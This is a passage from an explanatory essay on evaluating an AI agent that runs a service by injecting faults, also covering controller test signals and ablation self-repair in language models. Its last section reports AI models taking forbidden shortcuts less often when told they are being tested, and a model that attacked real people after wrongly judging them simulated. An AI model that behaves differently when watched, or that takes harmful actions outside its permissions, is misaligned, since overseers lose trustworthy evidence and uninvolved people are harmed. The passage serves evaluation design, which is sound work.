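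But these four runs don't show whether the agent or the fault used the spare capacity. The evaluator should record the same figure with the agent off. If it stays near 40%, the agent's response is using the servers. If it also drops to 9%, the fault itself is using them.

The size of the remaining reserve is also uncertain. If the use of capacity grows in proportion to the fault, a fault 1.3 times as large would exhaust the reserve, but only a run with a larger fault can confirm this. A longer run is also necessary, because if the reserve was still falling by 31 points an hour when the test ended, it would have run out 17 minutes later.

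A second fault could use up the reserve sooner. On an ordinary day, the service uses only 60% of its original capacity, so losing a tenth of the servers would be harmless. During the storage fault, the same loss would leave the service with 90% of that capacity when it needs 91%.

The average success rate could also hide poor service to a few customers. If 1,000 customers send equal traffic, the extra 0.01 percentage points could come from a single customer losing 10% of their requests. The evaluator can check this in the existing runs if they kept results for each customer.

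After removing the fault, the evaluator should check that the agent returns to about 12 actions an hour and that spare capacity returns to 40%. If they don't, the agent has left some of its changes in place.

Finally, the evaluator controlled the fault, so the agent may have had no way to remove it. To find out whether the agent prefers repair, the evaluator could inject a fault that the agent can fix, such as a wrong setting, and leave a quicker workaround available. Repeating this with many different faults would provide the missing evidence on whether agents mask faults more often than they repair them.

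### Test signals and looser controllers

Process engineers can also look for hidden faults without injecting any, by adding a small signal to a running controller's target and measuring the response.

If somebody raises the thermostat in the heated room by one degree when it is 0°C outside, the boiler needs to fire for 1.2 more minutes an hour with the window shut. With the window open it needs 2.7 more, because more of the heat escapes. On a colder day with the window shut, the boiler fires for longer overall, but an extra degree still requires only 1.2 more minutes an hour. The added firing time therefore reveals a loss of capability but is unaffected by a heavier load.

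The same distinction explains why Lippi and colleagues, in their September 2026 study of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, detected the loss of a feed (*p* < 0.0001 after correction for multiple comparisons) but not the warmer cooling water (*p* = 1.0). They switched the target for the purge, which releases gas from the plant, irregularly between 0.2 above and 0.2 below its usual value. They chose the purge because disturbing the temperature could have started a runaway reaction. In each condition, they made ten runs of ten hours and recorded the reactor pressure, the cooling valve and the composition of one product.

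The test does not measure the plant's reserve. It also takes more than four days for each condition, at ten runs of ten hours. That is easy in a simulation, but in a working plant the fault might change during that time.

Loosening a controller exposes faults by letting the error return. Suppose we remove the integral action from the heated room's thermostat, so that it just adds 4.8 minutes of firing for each degree of error. At 0°C outside, the room stays at 20°C with the window shut but drops to 16°C with it open. The open window now shows up on the thermometer, but the room is colder. Loosening a controller in a chemical plant could make a batch fail its quality check.

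Sometimes tightening the controller makes a fault easier to detect than loosening it does. Loosening worked in the example by Sun and Qin in which the fault shifted the control effort. They also simulated a shift in the controlled variable that the controller did not remove, and there a tighter controller raised the share of faulty samples detected from 94.3% to 97.7%. The tighter controller reduced the ordinary variation in the output that had been hiding some of the shift. No controller can remove all of that variation, because controllers always react after a delay. In their example, a shift had to reach 5.12 units to be reliably detectable with the original controller and 4.56 units with the best possible one.

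Retuning made the sticking valve move more, so Bin Shams and colleagues suggest choosing the tuning by weighing the cost of slow detection against the cost of poorer control. A plant could also limit the wear by retuning its controllers only for a short test and then restoring the usual settings.

### When disabling a part understates its role

Another weakness of switching off the agent in the worked evaluation is that the 2.74 points may understate its contribution. With the agent gone, programs may retry more often and engineers may step in, which would save some of the requests the agent had been saving.

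Researchers who study the inside of language models have run into a similar problem. A model processes text through a series of layers, each adding to a running result. To find out what a layer does, researchers disable it (called ablation) and see how much worse the output gets. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with what that layer had produced for other prompts.

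When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer, which moves information between words, the score of the model's preferred answer often fell by much less than the layer had contributed. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some late layers of another type, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that added ten points to an answer's score would appear to add only three.

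Earlier work on a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, had found "backup" parts that took over in the same way, and attributed them to dropout, a training method that disables parts of a network at random. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a necessary cause because their model was trained without it. They suggested that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident and so rewards backups, but described this as conjecture.

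These first results covered one model and one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, on ordinary training text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was imperfect, its amount varied greatly between prompts, and later parts of the model sometimes overcorrected. One cause they identified is a final step that rescales the running result. If removing a head makes the result smaller, the rescaling enlarges what remains, so some of the repair comes from this arithmetic and not from a backup taking over.

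The parallel with infrastructure is therefore limited. The model has no target to maintain, and neither study shows a reserve that runs down. But the measurement problem and the remedy are the same. McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer before and after disabling one, which is equivalent to recording the load on each unit during a fault. They also propose targeted ablations that account for backups. For the AI-run service, an evaluator could count retries and engineers' actions in the run with the agent off, then repeat the run with retries capped.

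### Harm, realism and load

The most informative experiments can hurt the people who use a system. In the worked evaluation, the hour with the fault present and the agent off caused 27,500 extra failures. Exposing only 1% of the traffic to the fault would reduce this to 275, but the agent would then have the whole service's spare capacity to handle one-hundredth of the problem. Spare capacity would fall by about 0.3 points instead of 31, so the evaluator would learn how many requests the agent rescues but not that it nearly exhausts the spare capacity when all traffic is exposed.

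A replica protects users completely but has a similar defect. If a full-size copy of the service receives a tenth of the real traffic, the same fault would take its servers from 6% busy to about 9%, and it would pass easily. Replaying recorded traffic at full volume would help, although it wouldn't reproduce the retries customers make when something fails. In hospitals and chemical plants, even a small live test may be unacceptable, so a simulator may be the only option.

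Unrealistic faults are another problem. In the OpenStack study, the language models' alterations to Nova crashed the service at start-up in 11 of 43 runs, compared with 1 of 23 for the fixed rules. The rules made smaller changes, which more often let the service keep running while the error spread to other parts. These smaller faults are more useful for finding masked stress, because a crash at start-up is hard to miss.

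Injected faults also tend to be sudden. Fouling that takes a year to use up a valve's reserve is hard to reproduce in an hour, and a system may detect the sudden version of a fault while hiding the slow one.

### Agents that recognise a test

An AI agent may behave differently if it recognises an injected fault as a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic's internal investigations found that, of its recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their own situation.

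A model may suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. According to Anthropic figures quoted by cheema, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A model judged whether awareness had shaped a choice, and cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. The share fell to 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and covers one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the effect is general,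 an agent might repair the cause of an injected fault but use a quick workaround for a real one.

Some tests make injected faults easy to recognise. The tool that Seyedghorban and colleagues built labels every injected fault in the system's traces, which helps researchers compare runs. An agent that investigates incidents by reading traces could read the labels, so an evaluator should store them where the agent can't see them. The evaluator can also compare the agent's responses to injected faults with its responses to similar natural faults. If the agent repairs most of the injected faults but only restarts the program after the natural ones, the test results are too favourable.

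The opposite mistake, taking a live system for an exercise, is more dangerous because the agent could take risks with real customers. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Before a live test, an evaluator should use permissions to limit what the agent can reach, and not rely on telling it which parts are real.
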